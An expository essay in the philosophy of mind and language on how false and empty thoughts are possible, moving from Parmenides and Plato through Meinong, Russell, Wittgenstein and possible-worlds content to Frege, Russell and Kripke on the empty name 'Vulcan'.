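# Thinking about what does not exist, and merely seeming to think

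## What is the difference between thinking something false and not thinking at all?

Philosophers use the word intentionality for the power of minds to be about things. Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs and a book can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything.

Some of what people think about does not exist. In the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for a planet inside the orbit of Mercury and named it Vulcan. A century earlier, many chemists held that burning wood gives off a substance called phlogiston. Neither exists. On one account, the astronomers and chemists had ordinary thoughts that happened to be false. On a rival account, at least some of them, the astronomers above all, never had the thoughts they took themselves to have, because a thought of that sort needs something to be about. This disagreement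 in the philosophy of mind and language also matters in practice, because evidence can correct a false belief, but someone who only seemed to have a belief needs to learn that the words referred to nothing.

### Content, reference and states of affairs

A thought, as the term is used here, is a mental state or event such as believing, doubting, hoping or suddenly realising. A person who believes or hopes always believes or hopes something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses "content" to mean that something. If Ava fears that the shop is shut and Ben hopes that it is, their attitudes have the same content. The content determines what would make the thought true (the shop's being shut) and what would make it false. Sentences also have content, which is what a speaker can use them to say, and a French sentence can have the same content as an English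 one.

Contents have parts. Thinking that the shop is shut requires some idea of what a shop is, and philosophers call reusable parts of this kind concepts. The concept of a dog, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, applies to each individual dog. A person uses the same concept in thinking that dogs bark and in wanting a dog.

Reference is the relation between a word or a thought and the thing it is about. The name "Saul Kripke" refers to Saul Kripke. There must be more to content than reference, as a standard example in Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) shows. A cordate is an animal with a heart and a renate is an animal with kidneys. If exactly the same animals have both, the two words refer to the same animals, yet someone who calls Dolly the sheep a renate and someone who calls her a cordate say different things about her. Most philosophers accept,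 however, that two words with the same content cannot refer to different things. This suggests a way to understand "Zeus", as a name that has content but refers to nothing. Speaks finds this explanation natural, but adds that theorists disagree about whether some kinds of word have content only if they refer. Much of the argument over Vulcan is about this question.

A state of affairs is a way for things to be. Some states of affairs obtain, and those are the facts; others do not. (Some authors use the phrase only for facts.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* takes two examples from Alvin Plantinga: Kareem Abdul-Jabbar's being more than seven feet tall, which obtains, and Spiro Agnew's being President of Yale, which does not. Anyone who works out odds counts ways that things are not. Two dice can land in thirty-six ways. In two of these the numbers add up to eleven,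 so the chance is 2/36, or 1/18. The calculation includes all thirty-six ways, although the dice will land in only one of them.

States of affairs also differ from contents. Marilyn Monroe and Norma Jean Baker were the same woman, so Monroe's being an actress and Baker's being an actress are the same state of affairs, which has the woman herself as a part. But someone could believe that Monroe was an actress and doubt that Baker was, so the two contents are different.

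### Four cases that are easy to confuse

People confuse several different failures by calling them all "thinking about what isn't so". It helps to ask, in each case, what would have to be so for the thought to be true.

In the *Blue Book*, which the Wittgenstein Project publishes, Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the example of someone in Cambridge who thinks that King's College is on fire when it is not. For the thought to be true, the college would only have to be burning, and a passer-by could check whether it was. Wittgenstein noticed that people use "object of thought" both for the thing someone thinks about and for what they think. In this example the thing exists, and the thinker can explain the words by pointing to the college and then to a fire somewhere else. Only the fact that the college is on fire is missing. How anyone can think what is not the case is an old puzzle, though Wittgenstein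 remarked that nothing is easier to do.

We can't explain what would make the thought that Vulcan is hot true in the same way, by saying that Vulcan would have to be hot, because there is no Vulcan. But perhaps the astronomers used the name as shorthand for a description, such as "the planet between the Sun and Mercury". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the belief that Vulcan is a planet roughly like this, in that its content includes a way of thinking of a planet, which people can have whether or not the planet exists. If the name is shorthand for that description, the thought would be true if there were a planet between the Sun and Mercury and it were hot.

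Many philosophers hold, however, that some thoughts, called singular thoughts, are about a particular thing more directly than any description is. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these thoughts are object-dependent, meaning that nobody could have one unless the thing existed. If the astronomers were trying to have a thought of that sort, it is hard to see which planet would have to be hot for them to be right. There is not even a state of affairs that fails to obtain, since a state of affairs that includes a planet cannot exist without the planet. So whether the question has an answer depends on what kind of thought a person must have to use a name like "Vulcan" with understanding, which philosophers still dispute.

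The thought that phlogiston escapes from burning wood is about a kind of stuff rather than a single object. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could describe how it was supposed to behave: things that burn contain it and lose it as they burn. For the thought to be true, a substance that behaves this way would have to exist and leave the wood. Most people would accept this and say that the chemists thought something false, rather than nothing at all. Some doubt remains, because words for kinds of stuff, such as "gold", seem to get part of their content from samples that people have handled, and nobody has handled a sample of phlogiston. If samples are needed to settle which stuff a word refers to, a description of expected effects may not settle what would count as phlogiston.

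In *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought*, Cappelen (2013) compares "blahbedy red" with "Nora is two years old" and asks what a theory of meaning must explain about the difference. The sentence about Nora is true if she is two, but there is no condition under which "blahbedy red" would be true. It isn't false either, because a false sentence has a true denial. If "King's College is on fire" is false, then "King's College is not on fire" is true, whereas putting "not" in front of "blahbedy red" only produces more nonsense. Nobody would mistake "blahbedy red" for sense, but the more worrying candidates for nonsense look respectable. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1932 that "the Absolute" and many other metaphysical terms had no more meaning than this, so that books full of them did not even contain false claims.

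### Failing in the sentence, in the saying and in the thinking

Carnap moved quickly from saying that a sentence has no content to saying that someone who utters it asserts nothing and thinks nothing. Cappelen separates these three failures. A sentence may lack content, a speaker may fail to say anything by uttering it, and a person may fail to have a thought when trying to think what it expresses.

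A sentence can lack a complete content, a speaker can fail to say anything, and a person can fail to think anything, but these failures don't always occur together. Several philosophers and linguists hold that many sentences don't by themselves have enough content to be true or false. "Jill is ready" might be one, since the words leave open what Jill is ready for. Someone who says it in the hall, when everybody has their coats on, still tells the others that Jill is ready to leave, and thinks so too. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic may know perfectly well that she wants water but produce only a mumble, so she thinks something without uttering a sentence or saying anything. A singer who has learned a Finnish song by ear utters sentences that have content, and any Finn in the audience can understand them, but the singer asserts nothing and does not think what the words mean.

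Cappelen is mostly interested in people who fail in all three ways at once without noticing. Cappelen calls the failure in thinking an "illusion of thought", a phrase borrowed from Gareth Evans for a mental event that seems to its subject to have content but has none. Whether such events can occur is controversial. Even if they can, the person's mind need not be blank, because they also have real thoughts during the illusion. These often include the belief that the sentence means something. That belief has content but is false, so someone can think something false and fail to think at the same time.

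### Externalism and internalism

Externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside that person, such as surroundings, history or other speakers. Hilary Putnam argued for a view of this kind about meaning in 1975 with a story about Twin Earth, a planet that duplicates Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is made of different elements. The story is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows what the local liquid is made of. A speaker on Earth and her exact double both say "Water is wet", but her sentence is true because of a fact about water, and her double's is true because of a fact about the other liquid. So the sentences differ in content, and it is then hard to deny that the beliefs do too, although the two speakers are internally identical. In 1979 Tyler Burge varied the other speakers instead of the liquid. In his example, a patient believes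 that he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for an ailment of the joints, and he would accept their correction, so his belief is about arthritis and is false. If the same man, internally unchanged, lived among doctors who also applied the word to his thigh trouble, he would have a true belief about a different ailment. Using a word to mean whatever the experts mean by it, as he does, is called deference. None of this implies that thoughts are outside the head. As Donald Davidson pointed out, sunburn is on the skin, yet a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it.

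Internalism is the view that the content of a thought depends only on what the thinker is like inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* puts this in terms of properties of the body, such as the brain. On this view, two people who match in every inner respect think the same things, wherever they live. Tim Crane, for one, rejects Burge's description of the patient. He holds that the patient has the same concept in both communities, one that covers the thigh, and never had the doctors' concept of arthritis. Other philosophers concede that ordinary content depends on surroundings and look for a second, "narrow" content that doubles share. Jerry Fodor proposed that this is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that yields a content about water for a thinker on Earth and a content about the other liquid for a thinker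 on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is not a content, because it is not true or false under any conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, defenders of narrow content have to define it and argue that it exists, because so many are convinced that ordinary content depends on surroundings.

Not all philosophers accept externalism. Gertler's *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (2012) cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers called themselves externalists. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 26.35% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

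The choice between internalism and externalism matters little for King's College or "blahbedy red", but a great deal for Vulcan. Imagine another solar system that differs from ours only in having a planet inside the orbit of its Mercury, and in it an astronomer who matches one of ours in every inner respect. That astronomer surely thinks something when saying "Vulcan is hot". An internalist must conclude that our astronomer thinks the same thing, since the two do not differ internally. An externalist can reply that the planet makes the difference, and that without it our astronomer has a thought with some other content, or no thought. Externalists don't have to say this, because externalism is only the view that some contents depend on surroundings. To conclude that our astronomer has no thought, they also need the claim that thoughts with names in them are object-dependent.

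For concepts of kinds, the case to consider is Paul Boghossian's Dry Earth. Its inhabitants are internally just like us and seem to see a clear liquid in their lakes and taps, but the liquid is an illusion, so their word "water" has nothing to refer to. Boghossian argues that externalists end up making implausible claims about what these people are thinking; other philosophers have defended externalism against this argument. The chemists who wrote about phlogiston were in a similar position, so a verdict on Dry Earth tends to apply to them too.

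### Derived content

A printed page can inform a reader that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, or misinform the reader if the printer gets the number wrong, but nobody concludes that the page has beliefs about museums. The ink shapes could, taken alone, mean anything. They mean what they do because people use and interpret such shapes in a certain way. Content that a thing has only because people gave it that content is called derived content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pictures and signposts also have derived content, and so do words, since a sound becomes a word only through the intentions of a speaker or a community.

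Original content, by contrast, does not come from anything else that already has content, and most philosophers locate it in minds. Speaks reports wide but far from universal agreement that the content of language can be explained in terms of the content of thought. The best-developed attempt starts from what speakers intend. On this account, a word means what it does because of the beliefs that people use it to produce in their hearers. Critics object that people also use words when thinking to themselves, with no hearer in mind.

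The content of a written page is derived entirely from people, but it can still be false, just as a belief can. A page with the wrong street number is an example. If someone wrote a treatise on Vulcan without having a thought to express, the treatise got no content from its author. It could still get content from the wider community of people who used the name, if their own thoughts had content.

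## How can anyone think what is not the case?

It is an ordinary mistake to think that King's College is on fire when it is not, but an old argument seems to show that nobody could make such a mistake.

1. Anyone who thinks must think something.
2. What is not so is nothing.
3. So anyone who thinks what is not so thinks nothing.
4. But anyone who thinks nothing is not thinking.
5. So nobody can think what is not so.

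If this were right, there would be no false beliefs. But people do have false beliefs, so the argument goes wrong somewhere. Philosophers have long disagreed about where, and each diagnosis involves a view of what a thought is.

### Parmenides and the *Theaetetus*

The argument goes back to Parmenides, who wrote a philosophical poem in the early fifth century BC in Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy. In Richard McKirahan's translation, he wrote that nobody can know or declare what is not, and that "that which is there to be spoken and thought of must be". He was concerned less with mistakes than with whether anything comes into being. He concluded that nothing ever does, since it would have to come from what is not, and nobody can think or speak of that.

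The second step sounds more plausible in Greek than in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* (2005) points out that classical Greek had no separate verb for existing, so speakers used the verb "to be". "What is not" could therefore mean either what does not exist or what is not so, and it is easy to confuse the two.

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), the young Theaetetus proposes defining knowledge as true opinion, and Socrates wonders how there can be false opinion. He first argues that a person either knows a thing or does not. Someone who knows neither Socrates nor Theaetetus will not mistake one for the other, and neither will someone who knows both. This argument is not very convincing, because a friend of both men might see Theaetetus from far away and think he was Socrates, an example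 that comes up later in the dialogue.

Socrates then turns from knowing to being, and compares thinking with the senses. Whoever sees, hears or touches must see, hear or touch some one thing that is. Theaetetus agrees that an opinion must likewise be about some one thing that is. Socrates concludes that an opinion about what is not is about nothing, and so is not an opinion.

The argument that false judgement is impossible relies mainly on comparing judging with sensing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* quotes Myles Burnyeat, who called this comparison a "scandalous analogy". Touching relates a hand to a thing, so if there is no thing, there is no touching. If judging related a mind to a thing in the same unstructured way, a false judgement would have nothing to be about. On the encyclopedia's reading, Plato saw that the argument was bad and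 was showing that anyone who models thinking on perceiving is committed to it.

### Theaetetus flies

Plato gave his answer in another dialogue, the *Sophist*, in which a visitor from Elea sets out to show that Parmenides was wrong. The visitor offers two sentences: "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies". Theaetetus, who is sitting, agrees that both are about him. The true one states facts about him as they are, and the false one states things other than the facts.

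Plato's visitor also says that a sentence needs at least a name and a verb. A speaker uses the name to pick out what the sentence is about and the verb to say something about it, so a string of names is not a statement. The speaker can therefore pick out the right man and say the wrong thing about him, and nothing in touching corresponds to this. The visitor adds that thought is silent speech, so what he has shown about sentences holds for thoughts too.

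He also corrects a mistake about the word "not". To call Simmias "not large" is only to say that his size is other than large, so he might be of middling size rather than small. Similarly, someone who says falsely that Theaetetus is flying is speaking of flying, which is other than what Theaetetus is doing. They are therefore not speaking of nothing, which directly contradicts step 2.

A sentence about Theaetetus is not false merely because what it ascribes to him is other than something true of him. Being snub-nosed is other than sitting, yet he is both. Some scholars take Plato to mean that flying differs from everything Theaetetus is. Others think he means that flying is incompatible with something Theaetetus is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little support for either reading in the text and suggests that Plato compared flying only with its alternatives. On that reading,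 "Theaetetus flies" is false because he is at rest and flying is a kind of motion, which rest excludes. Any of the three readings would answer the puzzle, because on each of them the false sentence is about a real man and a real activity.

### Are there states of affairs that do not obtain?

Plato explained what makes a thought false. He said less about what a person believes when their belief is false, a question that several philosophers wanted to answer around 1900.

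The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that people who judge or assume something have an "objective" before them. According to Ontology.co, an objective is a complex object with other objects as its parts. It is much like a state of affairs. Speakers can express it with a that-clause, and it may or may not be a fact. Meinong thought that objectives which are facts have the abstract sort of being that numbers have, which he called subsistence. Those that are not facts do not subsist, and *Things That Aren't There* (2023) gives the example of Bill Clinton's being a virgin. Meinong thought that people could still judge them, just as they could think about a golden mountain. So he agreed with Parmenides that what is not so has no being, but denied that this makes it impossible to think.

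This gives Meinong a simple account of truth, since a judgement is true if its objective has being. But he has to explain how a mind can be related to something that has no being of any kind. Nobody can lean on a wall that isn't there. Perhaps thinking differs from leaning in this respect, but the puzzle was whether it does, and Meinong's theory assumes that it does.

It may also be hard to tell non-obtaining states of affairs apart. *Plato's Explanation of False Belief in the Sophist* quotes Pelletier's example of earthquakes that are not happening. There is no answer to how many of them are not happening in Edmonton right now, or to whether any of them is the same as the one that did not happen in Calgary yesterday. This is a good objection to positing non-occurring events, but a weaker one to positing objectives. We can tell two objectives apart by their parts, provided that the parts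 are real. The objective that there is an earthquake in Edmonton today differs from the objective that there was one in Calgary yesterday, because they involve different cities and different days.

A philosopher could instead say, as Plantinga does, that states of affairs exist even when they do not obtain. On his account, Spiro Agnew's being President of Yale exists, and a person can believe it, but it does not obtain. Bertrand Russell once held a similar view but came to find it "almost incredible". *Russell's second thoughts about propositions* (Speaks 2007) quotes a 1910 passage in which he complained that the world would then contain falsehoods that did not depend on anyone's judging them, and that the difference between truth and falsehood would be inexplicable.

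The first half of this complaint is mostly distaste. Building plans exist whether or not anyone builds the house, and it is not obvious why a way for things to be should have to obtain in order to exist. To explain the difference between true and false, Plantinga can say that Agnew's being President of Yale obtains if and only if Agnew is President of Yale. This is a good answer, but it explains the difference by what Agnew is like, so Russell could fairly ask whether belief needs the extra object if Agnew, Yale and the presidency are enough.

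### Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio

Russell thought they were enough. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he took his example from Shakespeare and treated the characters as real people. Othello believes, falsely, that Desdemona loves Cassio. If his belief were a relation between Othello and a single object, Desdemona's love for Cassio, then there would have to be such an object, and the belief would be true. Russell concluded that there is no single thing that Othello believes. He therefore rejected step 1, if "something" in that step means a single thing.

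Some relations hold among more than two things. York is between London and Edinburgh, and nothing could be between if there were only two places in the world. Russell proposed that believing is a relation of this sort, which joins Othello to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio all at once:

Believes (Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio all exist, even though Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio is false. For the belief to be true, there would also have to be a second complex, made up of only Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in which loving joined the other two. Russell compared loving to a brick in Othello's belief, whereas it would be the cement in the fact that would make the belief true.

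Russell's theory gets rid of false objects, but it gives up some natural ways of talking. If Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, it seems to follow that there is something he believes, and Speaks asks what that could be on this theory. Also, if the things that are true are beliefs, it is hard to see how there could be truths that nobody has ever thought of.

A more technical difficulty is that Othello's belief has the same ingredients as the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. Griffin, in *Wittgenstein's criticism of Russell's theory of judgment*, traces Russell's attempts to solve this. In 1910 Russell said that the loving in the belief runs from Desdemona to Cassio. G. F. Stout replied that loving has no direction when it is only one of the ingredients and doesn't relate the others. In 1912 Russell said that believing puts the ingredients in order. But the ingredients are Desdemona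 and Cassio themselves, not stand-ins for them in Othello's head, and believing cannot arrange two people so that one loves the other. In 1913 Russell tried specifying separately which position each person would occupy in the complex.

By then Russell's student Ludwig Wittgenstein had found a deeper fault. If loving is one more item in the belief, nothing seems to stop another kind of item from taking its place. Felappi (2021), in *It is quite conceivable that judgment is a very complicated phenomenon*, imagines that Inge stands in the judging relation to Adrian, Beatrix and Carl. Inge would then be judging that Adrian Beatrix Carl. This is nonsense rather than a false judgement, because nothing would count as its being true. Wittgenstein's own example was the judgement that "this table penholders the book". He insisted that a correct theory must show why nobody can judge nonsense, and that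 Russell's did not.

He put the point more exactly in a letter that *Propositions, Truth, and Belief* quotes. If someone judges that *a* stands in the relation R to *b*, it must follow, without any further premise, that *a* either stands in R to *b* or does not. "Blahbedy red" fails this test. On Russell's theory, the conclusion follows only with the further premise that the items on the list are of the right kinds to go together.

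Russell tried adding the logical form of the judgement to the list, as a sort of template for the other items. In May 1913 he wrote to Lady Ottoline Morrell that Wittgenstein had refuted the theory he "used to hold", but that the correction needed was not very serious. He never finished the book that was going to include it. In 1919 he called the theory impossible, but he gave a different reason, that he no longer believed in a subject that does the judging. Scholars still disagree about what Wittgenstein's objection was. Hanks (2007), in *How Wittgenstein defeated Russell's multiple relation theory of judgment*, argues that it concerned how separate items come to form a single claim at all, and had little to do with restrictions on kinds of items.

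Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician who had studied with Russell, published a reply in 1919. As Felappi reconstructs it, the judging relation has places that accept only items of certain types. One place accepts only the sort of thing a verb expresses, so neither Carl nor any other person can fill it. Griffin instead suggests accepting that people do judge nonsense. For example, a sufficiently paranoid man might believe that the teapot sneered at him. Felappi answers that by Wrinch's standard this belief is false, not nonsensical, because a teapot is of the same logical type as a man, and men do sneer.

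Wrinch's rule does exclude nonsense, but it is less clear whether it explains why we can form a judgment from two people and loving but not from three people. Wrinch seems to have thought that judging simply is saying something of something. A natural way to explain this is that two people and loving could together be so or not be so, whereas three people could not. But that brings back the idea of a single thing that is so or not so, which Russell was trying to do without. Trueman has argued on similar lines that restrictions of this kind turn the theory back into its rival, and Felappi has defended Wrinch against him. The question still matters because, as van der Schaar reports in *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject*, Russell's theory has been revived, with Hanks among the philosophers who take inspiration from it.

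### The shadow of a fact

Twenty years later, in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein asked why anyone had expected a false thought to relate us to something. He was no longer looking for a better account of what that something was.

Part of Wittgenstein's answer is that "I expect him" has the same grammatical form as "I shoot him". We can expect a man who isn't there, but we can't shoot him. Similarly, the police can look for a thief who doesn't exist, but they can't hang him. If we take thinking to be like shooting or hanging, we will wonder how anyone can think about what doesn't exist.

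People who feel this difficulty often say that what we think is not the fact but something close to it, which exists whether or not the fact does. They call it a proposition, or the sense of a sentence. Wittgenstein called it a shadow and argued that it does not help. If someone thinks King's College is on fire when it is not, there is no fact for the shadow to be a shadow of. We would also have to explain what makes it the shadow of a fire at King's rather than of something else. Resemblance can't settle this, just as it can't settle whom a portrait depicts, since a bad portrait may not look like its sitter. The painter's intention settles whom the portrait depicts. But we can't explain the intention as a further picture in the painter's mind, because that picture could also be interpreted in more than one way. An arrow can be an order to walk the way it points or the opposite way, and a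 second arrow drawn to explain the first can also be read either way. The shadow was supposed to be a picture that nobody has to interpret, and it is hard to see how any picture could be like that.

He then pointed out that a picture need not resemble what it represents. A flat map of half the globe can be correct without looking like half a globe. If so, the sentence "King's College is on fire" can itself do what the shadow was for. It doesn't look like a burning college, but speakers can connect its words with the college and with fire whether or not the college is burning. In the same way, someone who wishes that Mr. Smith would come into the room can explain the wish fully beforehand, by showing who Mr. Smith is, what coming in is, and which room is meant.

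This argument counts against the view that contents explain how thoughts can be about the world, as if a content were an intermediary that represented things by itself. We can still say that Ava and Ben have attitudes with the same content, if that just records what each of them fears or hopes. Wittgenstein accepted that an English and a French sentence can have the same sense, but objected to the idea that there must therefore be a shadowy object, the sense, which both of them have. His own account leaves a good deal to explain about thoughts that nobody has put into words.

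### Believing in a largest prime

Some false beliefs, unlike the false belief that King's College is on fire, could not have been true, and these are a problem for accounts that work well for ordinary mistakes.

A schoolchild can easily believe that there is a largest prime number, even though there could not possibly be one. A short proof, adapted from one of Euclid's, shows why. Suppose that *p* is the largest prime. Multiply together all the primes up to *p* and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by some prime, so there must be a prime larger than *p*.

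Many philosophers have understood the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. The content of the belief that King's College is on fire is the set of worlds in which the college is burning. The belief is false if the actual world is not in that set. This account deals neatly with the old puzzle, because the set exists whether or not the actual world belongs to it.

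Suppose the content of a belief about a throw of two dice is the set of outcomes that would make it true. The belief that the numbers will add up to eleven then has a content with two outcomes, a five and a six in either order. If one gambler believes that the numbers will add up to thirteen, and another believes that they will add up to one, no outcome would make either belief true, so the content of each is the empty set. There is only one empty set, because sets with the same members are the same set. On this account, the two gamblers therefore believe the same thing, although they would place different bets.

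The same happens with mathematics. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had constructed a square equal in area to a given circle using only ruler and compasses, which is called squaring the circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann's work of 1882 showed that this is impossible. There is no possible world in which someone has squared the circle, and none in which there is a largest prime. So if the content of a belief is the set of worlds in which it is true, Hobbes also believed that there is a largest prime. Necessary truths would also all have the same content, since each is true in every world. Anyone who believes that two and two make four would already believe that there is no largest prime, and could learn nothing from the proof.

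Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds view, replies that people who make such mistakes are wrong about words. On his account, the schoolchild believes that the sentence "There is a largest prime" expresses a truth. It does in some possible worlds, because people there use the words differently, so the belief's content is not empty. That may be a good description of someone who has misunderstood "prime", but it fits badly with a student who understands the word and then follows the proof. The student seems to learn something about numbers, and someone who reads the proof in French seems to learn the same thing.

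The usual alternative is that contents are structured, with parts arranged in a certain way, as words are in a sentence. The content of Othello's belief might be written ⟨loving, ⟨Desdemona, Cassio⟩⟩, and swapping the two people gives a different content. The parts of the belief in a largest prime include the property of being prime and the relation of being larger than, whereas those of Hobbes's belief include circles, squares and equality of area. The contents therefore differ, even though neither could be true. The schoolchild understands "prime", "larger" and the rest, but has not noticed that no number could satisfy them all. Anyone who works through the proof needs the same content, since the proof begins by supposing that there is a largest prime.

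Structured contents inherit some of Russell's problems. A list is not true or false, so anyone who identifies contents with lists has to add a rule, such as that ⟨R, ⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩ is true if *a* stands in R to *b*. Even with such a rule, philosophers who worry about unity will ask why a list should represent anything as being the case. Philosophers also disagree about what the parts of a content are. If the part that corresponds to "Marilyn Monroe" is the woman herself, the beliefs about Monroe and about Baker have the same content after all. For this reason many philosophers take the parts to be, or to include, ways of thinking of things.

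Step 2 of the old argument is false on either view of the parts. If someone thinks that King's College is on fire when it isn't, what they think is still something, because it has parts with content that fit together in a certain way. So a false thought is possible if its parts have content, and this doesn't obviously require each part to correspond to something that exists. Wittgenstein was suspicious of the idea that we can only imagine new combinations of existing elements, such as a centaur made from a man's torso and a horse's legs. Someone might first have come across red by pressing on an eyeball, or by just imagining a red patch, without ever having seen a red thing.

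Names that refer to nothing are harder to explain. Plato's visitor got Theaetetus to agree that if "Theaetetus flies" were about nobody, it would not be a sentence. If the part of a content that corresponds to a name has to be the thing named, then the content of "Vulcan is hot" has a gap where the planet should be. If that part is instead a way of thinking of a planet, the astronomers who believed in Vulcan may have had it even though there was no planet.

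## Does a name that names nothing leave anything to think?

### The search for Vulcan

Mercury moves round the Sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that the perihelion moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures, or one degree in about 8,400 years.

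Le Verrier had solved a similar problem before. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position the night he received Le Verrier's letter. For Mercury, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or perhaps a belt of asteroids, closer to the Sun. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him about a black dot he had seen crossing the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited the doctor to question him, and in January 1860 announced the discovery of Vulcan, which he calculated went round the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours. Lescarbault received the Légion d'honneur. Two experienced observers thought they saw the planet in 1878, and astronomers searched for it during total eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the whole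 excess by the curvature of spacetime near the Sun.

Le Verrier certainly believed that there was a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. That belief does not involve the name "Vulcan", and it explains much of what the astronomers did. The dispute is about what else he thought, if anything, when he used that name to think that Vulcan was a planet. A theory of names also has to explain how people can truly say that Vulcan does not exist. It should address Neptune too, because as far as Le Verrier could tell, he was thinking about a new planet in the same way in both cases.

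### Sense without reference

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference from its sense, which is roughly the way the name presents the thing it refers to. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* also uses, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus but have different senses. Frege held that a name that refers to nothing can still have a sense. He said that "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep" expresses the same thought whether or not "Odysseus" refers to anyone.

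On this view, Le Verrier did have a thought when he thought that Vulcan was a planet, and he would have had the same thought if Vulcan had existed. But Frege also held that the truth of a sentence depends on what its parts refer to. Since "Vulcan" refers to nothing, "Vulcan is a planet" is neither true nor false, and Le Verrier's mistake was only to presuppose that the name referred. By the same reasoning, "Vulcan does not exist" should be neither true nor false, although it is plainly true. One solution is to read the sentence as a claim about the name, so that it amounts to "'Vulcan' does not refer". *Empty Names, Presupposition Failure and Metalinguistic Negation* traces this suggestion to a text Frege wrote in 1906.

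Frege was more dismissive of empty names in 1897, in a passage that the American philosopher Saul Kripke quotes in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*. He called names that fail to name anything "mock proper names", and said that instead of fiction we could speak of "mock thoughts". He thought a logician could ignore these, just as a physicist who studies thunder can ignore stage thunder. His examples were William Tell and the characters in a play by Schiller. He still allowed that "William Tell" has a sense, so a mock thought might be a real thought that nobody puts forward seriously. But theNature of the comparison suggests that a mock thought is not a thought, since stage thunder is not thunder. "Vulcan" also fits Frege's definition of a mock name, although Le Verrier used it sincerely. Gareth Evans and John McDowell later argued that a person who uses such a name sincerely fails to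 have the thought they seem to have.

### Russell's analysis

Russell avoided the gap between true and false by denying that ordinary names are really names. He took them to be disguised descriptions, and he took a description to make a general claim about what there is. Suppose that "Vulcan" is short for "the thing inside Mercury's orbit that causes the excess". Write V*x* for "*x* is inside Mercury's orbit and causes the excess" and P*x* for "*x* is a planet". Then "Vulcan is a planet" means:

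∃*x* (V*x* ∧ ∀*y* (V*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ P*x*)

The first part says that there is something, *x*, that is inside Mercury's orbit and causes the excess. The second part says that anything that does so is the same thing as *x*, so there is only one. The third part says that it is a planet. Nothing inside Mercury's orbit causes the excess, so the sentence is false. "Vulcan does not exist" drops the third part and denies the rest:

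¬∃*x* (V*x* ∧ ∀*y* (V*y* → *y* = *x*))

This is true, and it would also be true if a belt of asteroids had been pulling on Mercury, because no single thing would then have been the cause.

Le Verrier therefore had an ordinary false thought. Its content is complete without the planet, because it is built from properties and relations, such as being inside an orbit, which exist whether or not anything has them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existence* explains, Russell could deny that something exists by saying that nothing has certain properties, so he did not have to find a thing for the sentence to be about.

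The drawback is that every name must have a description that gives its meaning, and it is hard to say which description "Vulcan" has. Le Verrier might have offered "the planet that disturbs Mercury", and Lescarbault "the dot I saw in March". A newspaper reader might have known only that Vulcan was a new planet. If each of them used a different description, they had different thoughts when they agreed that Vulcan was hot. They could have shared a description that mentions the name, such as "the planet called 'Vulcan'". According to Barker's 2007 review of *Reference without Referents*, the philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that such descriptions are too sophisticated to attribute to ordinary speakers.

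### Kripke's objections

Kripke argued that descriptions of this kind do not give the meaning of a name, even when everybody agrees on them. The real Moses would still have been Moses if he had stayed out of religion and politics. Someone else who had done everything the Bible says Moses did would not have been him. Likewise, Neptune would still have been Neptune if a passing star had dragged it away before it could disturb Uranus.

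He also argued that descriptions can fail to pick out the right thing in the actual world. Some biblical scholars hold that Jonah existed although the stories about him are false. If they are right, the stories are about Jonah because speakers passed on his name in a chain that leads back to him. Conversely, suppose the Sherlock Holmes stories happened to be true of a detective Conan Doyle had never heard of. The stories would still not be about that detective, so he could not win a lawsuit for invasion of privacy merely by proving the coincidence.

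These arguments are weaker against Le Verrier than against later speakers, because he introduced the name for whatever was disturbing Mercury. If astronomers had found a planet disturbing Mercury, nobody would have asked whether it was Vulcan or only happened to resemble it. *empty names solutions* suggests treating names introduced through a false theory as names introduced by description, but points out the odd consequence that someone could believe something without knowing whether its content was general or about a particular thing. An externalist can probably accept this, having already accepted that how a thought seems to the thinker does not settle its content.

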